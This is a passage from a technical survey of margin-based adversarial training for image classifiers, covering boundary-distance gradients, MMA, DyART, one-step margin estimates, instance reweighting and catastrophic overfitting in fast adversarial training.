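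The numerator measures how much a change in the weights raises the logit margin at the old boundary point. The denominator converts that rise into a distance, and neither contains any terms from the search.

In the linear example, x̂ is (0.8, −0.6). The weight gradient of w·x̂ is x̂, and the input gradient is w, which has norm 5, so the formula gives x̂ / 5 = (0.16, −0.12). This matches the derivative of the distance w·x / ‖w‖.

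For other norms, the divisor is the dual norm of the input gradient. Ding and colleagues derive the formula for a smooth norm and a smooth loss, which excludes the l-infinity norm and ReLU networks. For ReLU networks, they prove the weaker result that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point still increases the margin. Xu and colleagues prove the formula for every norm from l1 to l-infinity, if the logit margin is differentiable at x̂ and x̂ moves smoothly. In the l-infinity case, they show that any coordinate that moved less than the maximum must have an input gradient of zero at x̂, since otherwise moving it further would have reached the boundary sooner. In the linear example, the l-infinity boundary point is about (0.571, −0.429) and the l1 norm of w is 7, so the gradient is (0.082, −0.061). Differentiating w·x / ‖w‖₁ directly gives the same result.

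The formula also avoids differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, which Deep Defense had to do. The term that involves this derivative is zero on the boundary, so training can treat the divisor as a constant.

The search does not have to be differentiable either. Bisection repeatedly halves an interval that contains the boundary, using yes-or-no comparisons, so unrolling it would give no useful gradient. On the score tanh(x − b), where unrolled DeepFool steps could give a badly wrong gradient, bisection finds the boundary at b, and the formula gives the correct derivative of the distance with respect to b, which is −1.

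### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues' method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), enlarges the margin of each correctly classified image until it reaches a chosen maximum. On misclassified images, it lowers the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead.

To find the boundary point, MMA first runs projected gradient descent to get a direction. It then bisects along that direction to find the perturbation size at which the model's answer changes, searching inwards if the attack succeeded and outwards if it failed. MMA uses that size as the attack's limit the next time training reaches the same image, so it stores only one number per image.

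To stabilise training, Ding and colleagues replace the highest rival score with the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the rival scores. This smooth maximum is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1) for K classes, which is about 2.2 for ten classes. The smoothed boundary therefore lies closer to the image than the real one, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin.

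The smoothed margin's weight gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to that of the cross-entropy loss, and the ratio of their lengths depends only on the total probability of the rival classes. That probability is always one half on the smoothed boundary, so the ratio is constant there. MMA can therefore train on cross-entropy at the boundary point, much as ordinary adversarial training does at the point where its attack ends.

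This simplification drops the division by the norm of the input gradient. For a single image, this changes only the length of the weight gradient, but in a batch it also changes how much each image contributes. Suppose the input gradient at the boundary has norm 0.5 for one image and 5 for another. The same rise in the logit margin moves the first image's boundary ten times as far, so the true gradient of the total margin gives that image ten times the weight, whereas MMA weights the two equally.

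The linear example shows the advantage of MMA over training with a fixed limit ε. The fixed-limit weight gradient is (2, 1) − ε · (0.6, 0.8). Its part perpendicular to w moves the boundary away and has length 1 for any ε, while its part along w has length 2 − ε and only rescales the score. At ε = 2, the input margin, the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), and all of it moves the boundary away. For general networks, Ding and colleagues prove that fixed-limit training on the logit margin maximises the input margin itself if the limit equals that margin, a lower bound on it if the limit is smaller, and an upper bound if the limit is larger, in which case the margin need not increase.

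Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this account. Training with a fixed l-infinity limit of 24/255 failed, leaving accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing. When the limit grew gradually from zero to 24/255, the network reached 41.1% accuracy under attack at 8/255. MMA trained successfully with a maximum margin of 32/255, reaching 84.4% accuracy on unperturbed images and 47.2% under attack at 8/255. In a separate l2 experiment on 500 training images, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 after fixed-limit training, compared with 20.4% after MMA.

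MMA had vanishing gradients in a different place. When Ding and colleagues trained only on the boundary points, the loss became very flat around the images, which made the boundary hard to find with projected gradient descent. They fixed this by adding the loss on unperturbed images, with a weight of one third, which made the loss steeper again.

### Dynamics-aware robust training

Xu and colleagues' method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), keeps the division. Its training loss is the ordinary loss on unperturbed images plus a penalty on small margins. The penalty is exp(−αR)/α for margins R below a cutoff and zero above it. On CIFAR-10 the cutoff is 16/255 and α is 3.

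The penalty's exponential shape matters little with these settings. Its slope is only 17% less at the cutoff than at a margin of zero, so training concentrates on vulnerable images mainly because of the cutoff. In a related experiment, robust accuracy was 50.03% with α = 8 and 49.65% with α = 0, which presumably gives every image within the cutoff the same weight.

DyART finds boundary points with the fast adaptive boundary attack. The original attack computes a gradient for every class at each step, which would be too slow for training. Xu and colleagues use a smoothed boundary like MMA's, but with a sharper maximum, so they need only one gradient per step. They take 20 steps, twice as many as in the adversarial training they compare DyART with. Before using the penalty, they train the network normally for ten passes through the data, because the margin is defined only for correctly classified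 images.

They clip gradients to a length of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but only to train the batch normalisation layers stably. With group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch, they train without clipping, so the clipping isn't evidence that the division causes explosions.

They also use the formula to measure how fast a training update moves the boundary away from each image, by multiplying the margin's weight gradient by the update. On a normally trained network, one DyART update moved the boundary closer to 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255. An adversarial training update on the same batch did so for about twice that share.

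### How the methods compare

The table gives Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness. The first three columns of figures are for networks with batch normalisation, and the last is for those with group normalisation.

| Method | Unperturbed | 8/255 | 16/255 | 8/255, group normalisation |
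|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% | 46.27% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% | 49.29% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 44.02% | 13.78% | 38.61% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% | 50.03% |

DyART beats TRADES only slightly at 8/255, but it is also 2.6 percentage points more accurate on unperturbed images. It beats adversarial training by 1.5 points with nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images. That lead grows to 3.8 points without clipping (last column), so clipping doesn't explain DyART's advantage.

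MMA does much worse here than in its original evaluation, where it slightly outperformed adversarial training at 8/255 (47.2% against 46.5%). That evaluation combined many runs of projected gradient descent, including attacks made against other networks, and AutoAttack may find perturbations that those runs missed. The networks and training settings also differed. Gradient masking could also explain the gap, but Ding and colleagues found no sign of it when they attacked the first 100 test images without using gradients.

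The table doesn't show whether the ten-point gap between MMA and DyART comes from the division that MMA drops, because the two methods also differ in their search, their penalty and the weight they give to unperturbed images. Adversarial training beats MMA by nine points without computing a margin, which suggests that a correct margin gradient is neither necessary for robustness nor enough to explain it.

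These results are from 2023 and don't show what the best current defences achieve. Even then, training data had a much larger effect than the choice between DyART and TRADES. With additional images from a generative model, DyART reached 63.89% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.69% on unperturbed images.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares two methods that add a margin term to the ordinary loss. *ExGrad* (2026) holds an adversarial input fixed and tests three candidate weight updates on it. For each update, it moves the weights slightly, measures the change in the logit margin, and restores the weights. This approximates the numerator of the margin formula for each candidate without differentiating the attack. *ExGrad* normalises the result by the spread of the class scores instead of the input gradient, so it measures a change in scores rather than distance.

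### What can still go wrong

Dividing by the input gradient can still make the gradient explode. Suppose that inputs lie on a line, the image is at 0, and the model predicts a rival class in a small pocket around 5, where (x − 5)² is less than c. The nearest boundary point is 5 − √c, the slope of the logit margin there has size 2√c, and the gradient of the distance with respect to c is −1/(2√c). This is −5 for c = 0.01 and −50 for c = 0.0001. Training that enlarges the margin shrinks the pocket, so the gradient explodes as training comes close to removing the pocket. When the pocket disappears, the nearest boundary point jumps to another part of the boundary. Xu and colleagues note that the boundary's speed typically goes to infinity when a boundary point disappears in this way.

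This kind of explosion is easier to control than one from unrolling. The division scales an image's whole weight gradient by one positive number, so it can't reverse the gradient's direction. A defender can cap that number for each image before averaging over the batch.

The formula is also exact only if the search ends at a locally nearest boundary point. If another part of the boundary is closer, the gradient still describes only the distance to the part the search found. In the earlier ellipse example, where the score was x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, treating the subtracted 4 as a weight gives −0.180 at the nearest boundary point and −0.188 at DeepFool's end point, an error of about 4%. The error could be larger if the search ends farther from the nearest point, especially if the weights affect different parts of the boundary differently.

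DyART's searches are less accurate than the theory assumes. In the l-infinity norm, the input gradient should be close to zero in every coordinate that moved less than the maximum. Xu and colleagues found that 100 steps on the exact boundary gave good boundary points for about 85% of correctly classified images, but after 20 steps hardly any points met this condition. In training they therefore check only that each point is close to the smoothed boundary and that the coordinates that moved furthest went in the right direction. About 95% of the points pass, and they discard the rest. DyART's results suggest that approximate boundary points are useful, although its gradients are not exact.

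Finally, the search has to reach the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues found vanishing input gradients mainly far from the boundary, so evaluating the formula on it avoids most of them. But a search that starts at the image may encounter one on its first step. If the gradient at the image is exactly zero, the search has no direction and may never find a boundary point at which to apply the formula.

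## Estimating the distance from one linear approximation

A defender can estimate the distance to the decision boundary without an iterative search by assuming that the logit margin keeps the slope it has at the input. This takes one evaluation of the network and one input gradient.

### The one-step formula

Let m be the logit margin at the input x, and let g be its input gradient. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the logit margin after a small perturbation δ:

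m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ.

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the distance formula for a linear classifier gives the size of the smallest perturbation that brings it to zero:

|m(x)| / (dual norm of g).

With the l2 norm, this estimate is the length of DeepFool's first step. When there are several rival classes, a careful defender applies the formula to each and takes the smallest result, as DeepFool does. This requires computing a gradient for each class.

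The gradient of this estimate with respect to the weights contains no product over steps. But g is already a derivative with respect to the input, so differentiating its norm with respect to the weights requires second derivatives, which take extra memory and computation.

### A training loss built on the formula

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, turned the formula into a training loss. For an image of class y and a rival class i, the loss is

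max(0, γ − d), with d = (f_y − f_i) / (10⁻⁶ + dual norm of ∇f_y − ∇f_i).

Here f_y and f_i are the two scores, γ is the distance that training aims for, and 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero. A correctly classified image adds to the loss only if its estimated distance is below γ. For a misclassified image, d is negative, so the loss exceeds γ. The loss for an image is either the sum of the terms for its rivals or the largest of those terms. On ImageNet, the researchers used only the highest-scoring rival, because including more slowed training without improving the results.

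They also apply the formula at hidden layers. A hidden layer's output is the input to the rest of the network, so the formula estimates how far that output could move before the answer changes. The extra gradients require little extra computation, since backpropagation computes them on its way to the input. However, a large distance at a hidden layer does not guarantee a large input margin. If one layer multiplies its outputs by 10 and the next divides by 10, the hidden distance grows tenfold but the decision boundary does not move. In the experiments, networks trained with margins at several layers still did better than those trained with an input margin alone.

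Elsayed and colleagues recompute the denominator at every training step but treat it as a constant during backpropagation. This avoids second derivatives, and training took only 20% to 60% longer than with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Xu and colleagues' criticism that the method needs a prohibitive amount of computation applies only to a version that differentiates the denominator, because only that version needs the classifier's Hessian.

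The shortcut omits the effect of the weights on the slope. In the earlier linear example, a small update along its gradient increases the distance only 45% as much as an update of the same length along the correct one. Elsayed and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the two versions on MNIST, whereas blocking this gradient clearly hurt Yan and colleagues' digit classifier. The Elsayed network already reached 99.4% accuracy with cross-entropy alone, which left little room for a difference.

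### What the loss achieved

Elsayed and colleagues attacked their networks with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. They computed some perturbations on the network under test and transferred others from a separate, ordinarily trained network. With transferred perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST, the ordinary network kept 67% accuracy and the best margin-trained network kept 90%. On CIFAR-10, margin training improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points at the same limit. On ImageNet, a single-step attack computed on the network under test left the ordinary network with 33% accuracy and the margin-trained one with 44%, while both had about 78% on unperturbed images.

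The transferred attacks give the margin-trained networks an advantage, since perturbations made against one ordinary network probably work better on another ordinary network than on a margin-trained one. The direct attack on ImageNet is weak. An undefended network keeps a third of its accuracy at a limit of 0.1, or about 25/255, although DeepFool fooled an ordinary ImageNet network with far smaller changes. On MNIST, one margin-trained network outperformed Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under direct attack, but a stronger attack is needed to show whether it was more robust.

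The choice of γ may also have limited the method's performance. On CIFAR-10, γ was between 5,000 and 20,000, while the average estimated distance at the input layer was about 100 after margin training and 70 after ordinary training. Most images were therefore probably far below the threshold γ, where the loss decreases linearly with distance, as in the penalty that worked badly in *Deep Defense*.

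The loss did help with other problems. When the researchers replaced 80% of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, the l2 version reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. With only 68 training images, the l-infinity version was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate.

### How large the error can be

In one dimension, the score at x equals the true distance multiplied by the average slope between the boundary and x. The estimate divides that score by the slope at x, so it is wrong by a factor of

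(average slope between the boundary and x) / (slope at x).

The estimate is too large if the score levels off away from the boundary and too small if the score gets steeper. In the ellipse example, the score gets steeper and the estimate was 20% too small. For the score tanh(x), which levels off away from its boundary at 0, the estimate is sinh(2x)/2. The last column shows how fast the estimate changes as the input moves away from the boundary. This rate would be 1 for the exact distance.

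| True distance | Estimate | Derivative of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 101 | 202 |

The gradient can therefore explode even with one step, because a single division by a small slope is enough. As with unrolled steps, treating the denominator as a constant prevents this by making the derivative exactly 1 in every row.

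With more dimensions, the error depends on the curvature of the score. Let e be the estimate in the l2 norm, let M be the largest curvature in the neighbourhood of the input, and define

q = M · |m| / ‖g‖².

This is the same ratio that limits the curvature term in DeepFool's Jacobian. Taylor's theorem with this limit on curvature shows that the true distance is at least

e · (√(1 + 2q) − 1) / q

and, if q is at most 1/2, no more than

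e · (1 − √(1 − 2q)) / q.

For q = 0.1, the true distance is within about 6% of the estimate. In the ellipse example, q is 0.4 and e is 0.447, so the distance must be between 0.382 and 0.618, and the true value is 0.558. For tanh at x = 2, q is about 149. The lower limit is 1.5 and there is no upper limit, so the estimate of 13.6 gives very little information about the true distance of 2.

### Following the gradient to the boundary

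*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini et al., 2022) proves an error bound for a method between the one-step formula and a full search. The method computes the gradient once, at the input, and then searches along that line for the boundary, for instance by bisection. In the ellipse example, it finds a boundary point at a distance of 0.571, which is 2% more than the true distance. Because the method ends on the boundary, it can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it.

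The theorem assumes a smooth classifier whose gradient is nonzero near the boundary. If G is the smallest gradient norm there and M the largest curvature, any input within about 0.135 · G/M of the boundary has a line distance of at most 1.46 times the true distance. The defender could divide the line distance by 1.46 to get a guaranteed lower bound on the true distance. For a linear classifier, M is zero, so the guarantee holds at any distance.

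G and M are hard to compute for a deep network, so Brau and colleagues estimated the radius of this neighbourhood from test images instead. The table gives average l2 distances for four networks, with a more computationally intensive penalised search as the reference. The last column gives the estimated radius within which the factor of 1.46 holds.

| Dataset | Reference | Along the gradient | DeepFool | Radius |
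|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.33 | 1.65 | 1.71 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| German traffic signs | 2.62 | 3.67 | 3.14 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient at the input leads to a boundary point that is, on average, more than twice as far away as the reference, and the radius covers only images much closer to the boundary than average. Brau and colleagues then ran four attacks, limiting each perturbation to the line distance divided by 1.46. None succeeded on MNIST or traffic-sign images inside the radius, but the attacks broke the bound for one image in each of the other two datasets. A radius estimated from data is therefore useful for predicting robustness but does not certify it.

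### Measurements of the one-step estimate

Brau and colleagues' line search removes the error from assuming a constant slope. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured the one-step formula itself against a modified DeepFool that takes a quarter of each step and can step back after crossing the boundary. This modified DeepFool found shorter distances than a general-purpose constrained optimiser.

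Mouton compared the one-step estimate with the searched distance on 500 training images for each of 20 networks, ten from each of two groups. The average estimate was too large for all ten networks in the first group, and slightly high or slightly low for those in the second. For individual images, the formula was accurate when the searched distance was very small and became less reliable as the distance grew. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had earlier found that it consistently and severely underestimates larger distances in fully connected networks. Because the formula can overestimate or underestimate, no fixed correction factor would repair it. It works best on vulnerable images, whose distances are small, so a defence that concentrates on them is less exposed to its errors.

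A more accurate distance was not always more useful. Mouton also used average input margins to predict how networks would rank by accuracy on new images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, averaged 0.24 with the one-step formula and 0.26 or 0.19 with the search, depending on its step size. The rankings were poor because input margin was only weakly related to accuracy, not because of error in the distances.

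### Making the approximation exact

In a ReLU network, the error comes from the edges of the linear regions, so q computed at the input is almost always zero, even when the estimate is badly wrong. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* measures the distance to the nearest edge by applying the linear formula to each hidden unit, dividing the absolute value of the unit's input by the dual norm of its gradient. If this edge is closer than the estimated boundary, the distance to it is a lower bound on the input margin.

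In normally trained networks, the regions are too small for this bound to be useful. The paper therefore adds two penalties to the training loss, one for images too close to a region edge and one for images too close to the estimated boundary. Enlarging the regions makes the one-step estimate exact for more images. The method finds the exact input margin for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset.

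### Penalising the input gradient

A defender can also increase the estimated distance without computing it, by adding the norm of an input gradient to the training loss. The classification loss increases the logit margin while the penalty limits the margin's slope, so the ratio of margin to slope tends to grow. Sokolić and others applied a penalty of this kind to a network's Jacobian. Yan and colleagues say it greatly improves accuracy when training data are scarce, but relies on strong approximations.

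The reasoning would be rigorous if the penalty kept the slope at or below some K everywhere, because the input margin would then be at least the logit margin divided by K. But the penalty acts only at the training images, and a network can be flat there and steep a short distance away. For example, if the score is tanh(ax), where a is a weight, raising a from 1 to 10 lowers the slope at x = 0.5 from 0.79 to 0.0018. The boundary is still 0.5 away, but the one-step estimate of that distance rises from 0.59 to 551.

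Training directly on the one-step estimate gives the same false reward. At a = 10, the derivative of the estimate with respect to a is 496, but the true distance doesn't depend on a. Treating the denominator as a constant reduces this derivative to 0.05, so training still pushes a in a useless direction, but only weakly. Elsayed and colleagues also cap the loss to keep training stable when the denominator is small.

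### Avoiding the second derivative

Like the one-step formula, a gradient penalty normally requires differentiating twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the weights. Finite differences avoid the second differentiation. Let L be the loss, and let v be the unit vector along its input gradient. The slope of L in the direction v equals the norm of the gradient, and for a small h it is approximately

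(L(x + h·v) − L(x)) / h.

The direction v is the unit vector that maximizes this slope, so by the argument behind Danskin's theorem, we can treat v as constant when differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights. The penalty's weight gradient is then the weight gradient at x + h·v minus the weight gradient at x, divided by h. Finding v requires one more gradient, taken with respect to the input.

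For example, let L = θx² with weight θ and input x = 1. The input gradient is 2θx, and its derivative with respect to θ is 2x, which equals 2 here. The weight gradient is x², which is 1 at x = 1 and 1.0201 at x = 1.01. The difference between these two values, divided by the step h = 0.01, is 2.01, close to the correct value of 2. A smaller h reduces this error until rounding error dominates, because the computer is subtracting two almost equal numbers.

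A larger h can help in a ReLU network, because the second point may lie in another linear region and reveal a change of slope that the exact derivative misses. For l-infinity perturbations, v is the sign of the gradient, and x + h·v is the input that the fast gradient sign method produces. The penalty then compares the loss before and after a one-step attack, so it is closely related to adversarial training with a single small step.

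### Using distance as a training weight

Some methods run ordinary adversarial training and use the estimated distance only to weight the loss of each perturbed image. They treat the weight as a constant, so no gradient passes through the distance estimate, and the estimate can be crude or discontinuous.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced one such method, GAIRAT. It starts from the observation that even large networks struggle to fit all their adversarial training data: after 100 passes through CIFAR-10, their error on perturbed training images was still well above zero. GAIRAT therefore concentrates on images near the boundary. It measures nearness by κ, the number of projected gradient descent steps needed to change the predicted class, up to a maximum of K. The paper's example of a weight, before normalisation over the batch, is

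(1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where a larger λ makes the weights more equal. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that GAIRAT gives all images equal weight at the start of training, when the boundary is still uninformative.

With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.88 for κ = 4, 0.5 for κ = 5, 0.12 for κ = 6 and 0.00005 for κ = 10. One extra step, from κ = 5 to κ = 6, thus cuts an image's weight to about a quarter.

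The step count is a poor measure of distance for such a steep rule. An attack that moves each pixel by up to 2/255 per step, within a limit of 8/255, can reach the limit in four steps. After that, it can only move around inside the same box. An image that changes class at step 5 and one that changes at step 9 may be equally far from the boundary, but their weights are 0.5 and 0.0003. The count also depends on the attack's path, and a flat loss can slow the attack and make a vulnerable image look safe.

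MAIL, which Liu and others proposed in 2021, instead bases its weight on a margin at the network's output. Xu and colleagues describe this as the logit margin. It varies continuously and requires no step count, but it isn't divided by the slope. If two images have logit margins of 2 and 4 and gradient norms of 1 and 8, their one-step distances are 2 and 0.5. The second image is more vulnerable, but MAIL would rank it as safer. A margin between probabilities would have the same problem and could also saturate.

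### Why the weights did not help

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES adds MAIL's weights to TRADES, so TRADES is its closest baseline, while GAIRAT modifies plain adversarial training.

| Method | Unperturbed | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
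| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96% | 77.65% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 16.98% |

Both weighted methods were about one percentage point more accurate than their baselines on unperturbed images, but they were less robust to perturbations of size 8/255, GAIRAT by 15 points and MAIL-TRADES by 4. Neither method differentiates through the attack's steps, so vanishing or exploding gradients can't explain these results.

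GAIRAT's original experiments found that it improved robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) retrained the method on CIFAR-10 without additional data and found it more vulnerable than adversarial training, although the attack did not reduce its accuracy to zero. Running projected gradient descent for more steps made little difference, which is a sign of subtle gradient masking, according to the paper. Weighting images by step count could make such masking worse. If the loss becomes flat around an image, the attack needs more steps, so GAIRAT lowers the image's weight and training does less to correct the flatness.

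The weighting rule may also contribute to GAIRAT's deficit. Accuracy at 8/255 counts the images that survive an attack of that size, but GAIRAT gives these images almost no weight, so training can let the boundary move back towards them. This explanation fits the growth of the deficit from 2 points at 2/255 to 15 at 8/255. It also fits the success of DyART, which weights images almost evenly up to 16/255 and beat both baselines at 8/255.

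DyART differs from GAIRAT in its distance estimate, its weighting rule and its training gradient, so its success doesn't show which of GAIRAT's choices caused the loss. A more direct test would keep GAIRAT's weighting rule and replace the step count with a distance found by search.

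## Finding the direction in one step, and how such training can fail

The input gradient used in the one-step distance estimate also gives a direction for perturbing the input. Ordinary adversarial training fixes the size of the perturbation in advance, so it needs only the direction. A defender can replace the multi-step attack used in training with one step of the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

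### What one step saves and what it assumes

Each training update needs 11 forward and backward passes with a ten-step attack, but only 2 with a one-step attack. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran more than 20 fast methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, plain one-step training took 33 minutes and multi-step training took 116.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that the step finds the worst perturbation in the l-infinity box if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the box. It is also enough, and a weaker condition, that no coordinate of the gradient changes sign inside the box, because the loss then keeps rising along every coordinate and the step ends at the worst corner. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the step relies on one gradient to describe the loss across all of them.

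The one-step attack works well early in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in the box around it, which is 1 for a linear loss. In a ResNet-18, it was 0.85 before training and 0.95 shortly before the problem described below. Until then, the average loss under a multi-step attack was never more than 5% higher than under the one-step attack.

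### How the collapse happens

One-step training can fail suddenly, a problem that Wong, Rice and Kolter identified in 2020 and called catastrophic overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy against projected gradient descent fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. Accuracy against the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped to 0.05.

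An example shows how both accuracies can be right. Let t be the distance moved along the one-step direction, as a fraction of the full step, and suppose that the logit margin is 1 − 1.5t. At t = 1 the margin is −0.5, so the attack succeeds, and training raises the margin at that point. It could do so by making the line less steep, for instance 1 − 0.5t, which is positive along the whole step. It could also bend the line into

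1 − 6t + 6t².

This margin is 1 at the end of the step, the same as at the image, so the one-step attack now fails. Between t = 0.21 and t = 0.79, however, the margin is negative. Projected gradient descent with steps a quarter as long reaches t = 0.5 in two steps and stays there, because the slope is zero at this minimum, where the margin is −0.5. Training computes the loss only at t = 1, where the bent curve has a larger margin than the straight one (1 against 0.5), so the training loss does not penalize the bend.

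Once the margin has bent in this way, the training perturbations are harmless and the network is in effect training on easy images. To follow the change, Pan (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which stayed robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Accuracy against an attack of three small steps rose to 86%, so a weak test can miss the collapse too.

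The one-step perturbation may even help the network classify the image, because the attack computes the perturbation from the true label and can leave a trace of that label in the image. In one experiment, collapsed networks classified 95% of perturbed test images correctly but only 85% of unperturbed ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) therefore groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger.

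Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

The input gradient grows when the collapse comes, so this failure is not a vanishing gradient, and one-step training has no chain of steps to differentiate. In the example, the slope at the image steepens from −1.5 to −6. In real networks, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that the input gradient's norm rose by several orders of magnitude. The gradient is still correct at the image, but it no longer describes the rest of the box. Taking one step avoids long products, but it depends on local linearity, which training can destroy.

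### Whether the fixed size is to blame

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fixed size of the perturbation rather than its direction. They tested 100 points along each step, looking for images that the network classifies correctly both unperturbed and after the full step, but wrongly somewhere in between. The share of such images rose in the same epoch that robustness collapsed. When the share fell back to zero for a while, robustness returned.

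Their remedy keeps the direction of the step but checks several sizes. With three checkpoints, the network classifies the image after one third, two thirds and all of the step, and training uses the smallest size that causes an error. In the example, the margin is −0.33 at one third of the step, so training would use that point and start to remove the dip. Each checkpoint requires only a forward pass. If the network already misclassifies the unperturbed image, training uses that image unchanged, as max-margin adversarial training does.

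The remedy prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs. With three checkpoints, accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.3% after 3.9 hours of training, compared with 0.0% after 3.2 hours for one-step training with a random start. Using the remedy's average perturbation size in each epoch for every image did not prevent the collapse, so the size has to be chosen for each image. Ordinary training with a multi-step attack took longer but was more accurate, reaching 34.8% in 4.5 hours with two steps and 39.4% in 11.1 hours with seven.

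Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a ten-step attack but pushed every coordinate of the resulting perturbation to its limit, so that all perturbations had the full size. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the unmodified attack, so a fixed size is evidently harmless when the direction comes from ten gradients. The collapse seems to need both a fixed size and a direction from a single gradient, and changing either can prevent it.

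De Jorge and colleagues also tested Kim and colleagues' remedy with a shorter training schedule, and it reached 33.0% accuracy at ε = 8/255 but only 1.9% at 16/255. Multiplying each one-step perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1 avoided the collapse at every ε they tried, and gave better robustness than the checkpoints. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that varying the perturbation size helps, but suggests that their method chooses sizes that are too small. Training on the smallest successful perturbation probably explains why their networks are unusually accurate on unperturbed images (89.0%) but not very robust.

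Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, choose the size from two slopes of the loss, one at the start of the step and one at its end. Training already computes the gradients for both. If the slope at the end is v times the slope at the start, and the slope changes at a steady rate, the loss peaks at a fraction

1 / (1 − v)

of the step. Taking the loss in the example to be minus the margin, the slopes are 6 and −6, so v is −1 and the peak is at one half, exactly where the margin is lowest. The method averages v over many batches and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the estimated peak, up to a fixed maximum. Teymourian and colleagues report that this consistently prevents the collapse and matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier one-step methods, with the same settings on every dataset.

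### Straighter losses and stronger noise

Wong, Rice and Kolter's remedy was to add random noise within the box before computing the gradient, take the step, and clip the result back into the box. This works at ε = 8/255 but fails at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the improvement to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. When they reduced the ordinary step from 8/255 to 7/255 without adding noise, they got 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with noise. Both figures come from runs they stopped before any collapse.

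Their own method, GradAlign, enforces the missing linearity directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η)),

where g is the input gradient and η is random noise within the box. Unlike a penalty on the gradient's norm, this one ignores length, so a network can't lower it just by flattening the loss. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255. Its weight gradient requires second derivatives, however, which makes training about three times as slow as plain one-step training.

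De Jorge and colleagues' method, N-FGSM, needs no second derivatives. It

1. adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to every pixel,
2. computes the input gradient at the noisy image,
3. moves every pixel by ε according to the gradient's sign, without clipping the result.

Clipping the total change to ε can cancel the adversarial step at a pixel. If the noise has moved the pixel by 1.5ε and the step adds another ε, clipping reduces the change to ε, the same as clipping the noise alone would give. Without clipping, every pixel keeps its full adversarial step, but the total change can reach 3ε.

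These perturbations have an average squared l2 length 2.33 times that of the plain one-step attack, compared with 0.79 times for Wong and colleagues' version, so short perturbations can't fully explain why noise helps. Length alone doesn't help either, since larger steps without noise still led to collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around a test image stayed close to linear after training with N-FGSM, much as it does with GradAlign, so strong noise seems to keep the loss nearly linear without an explicit penalty.

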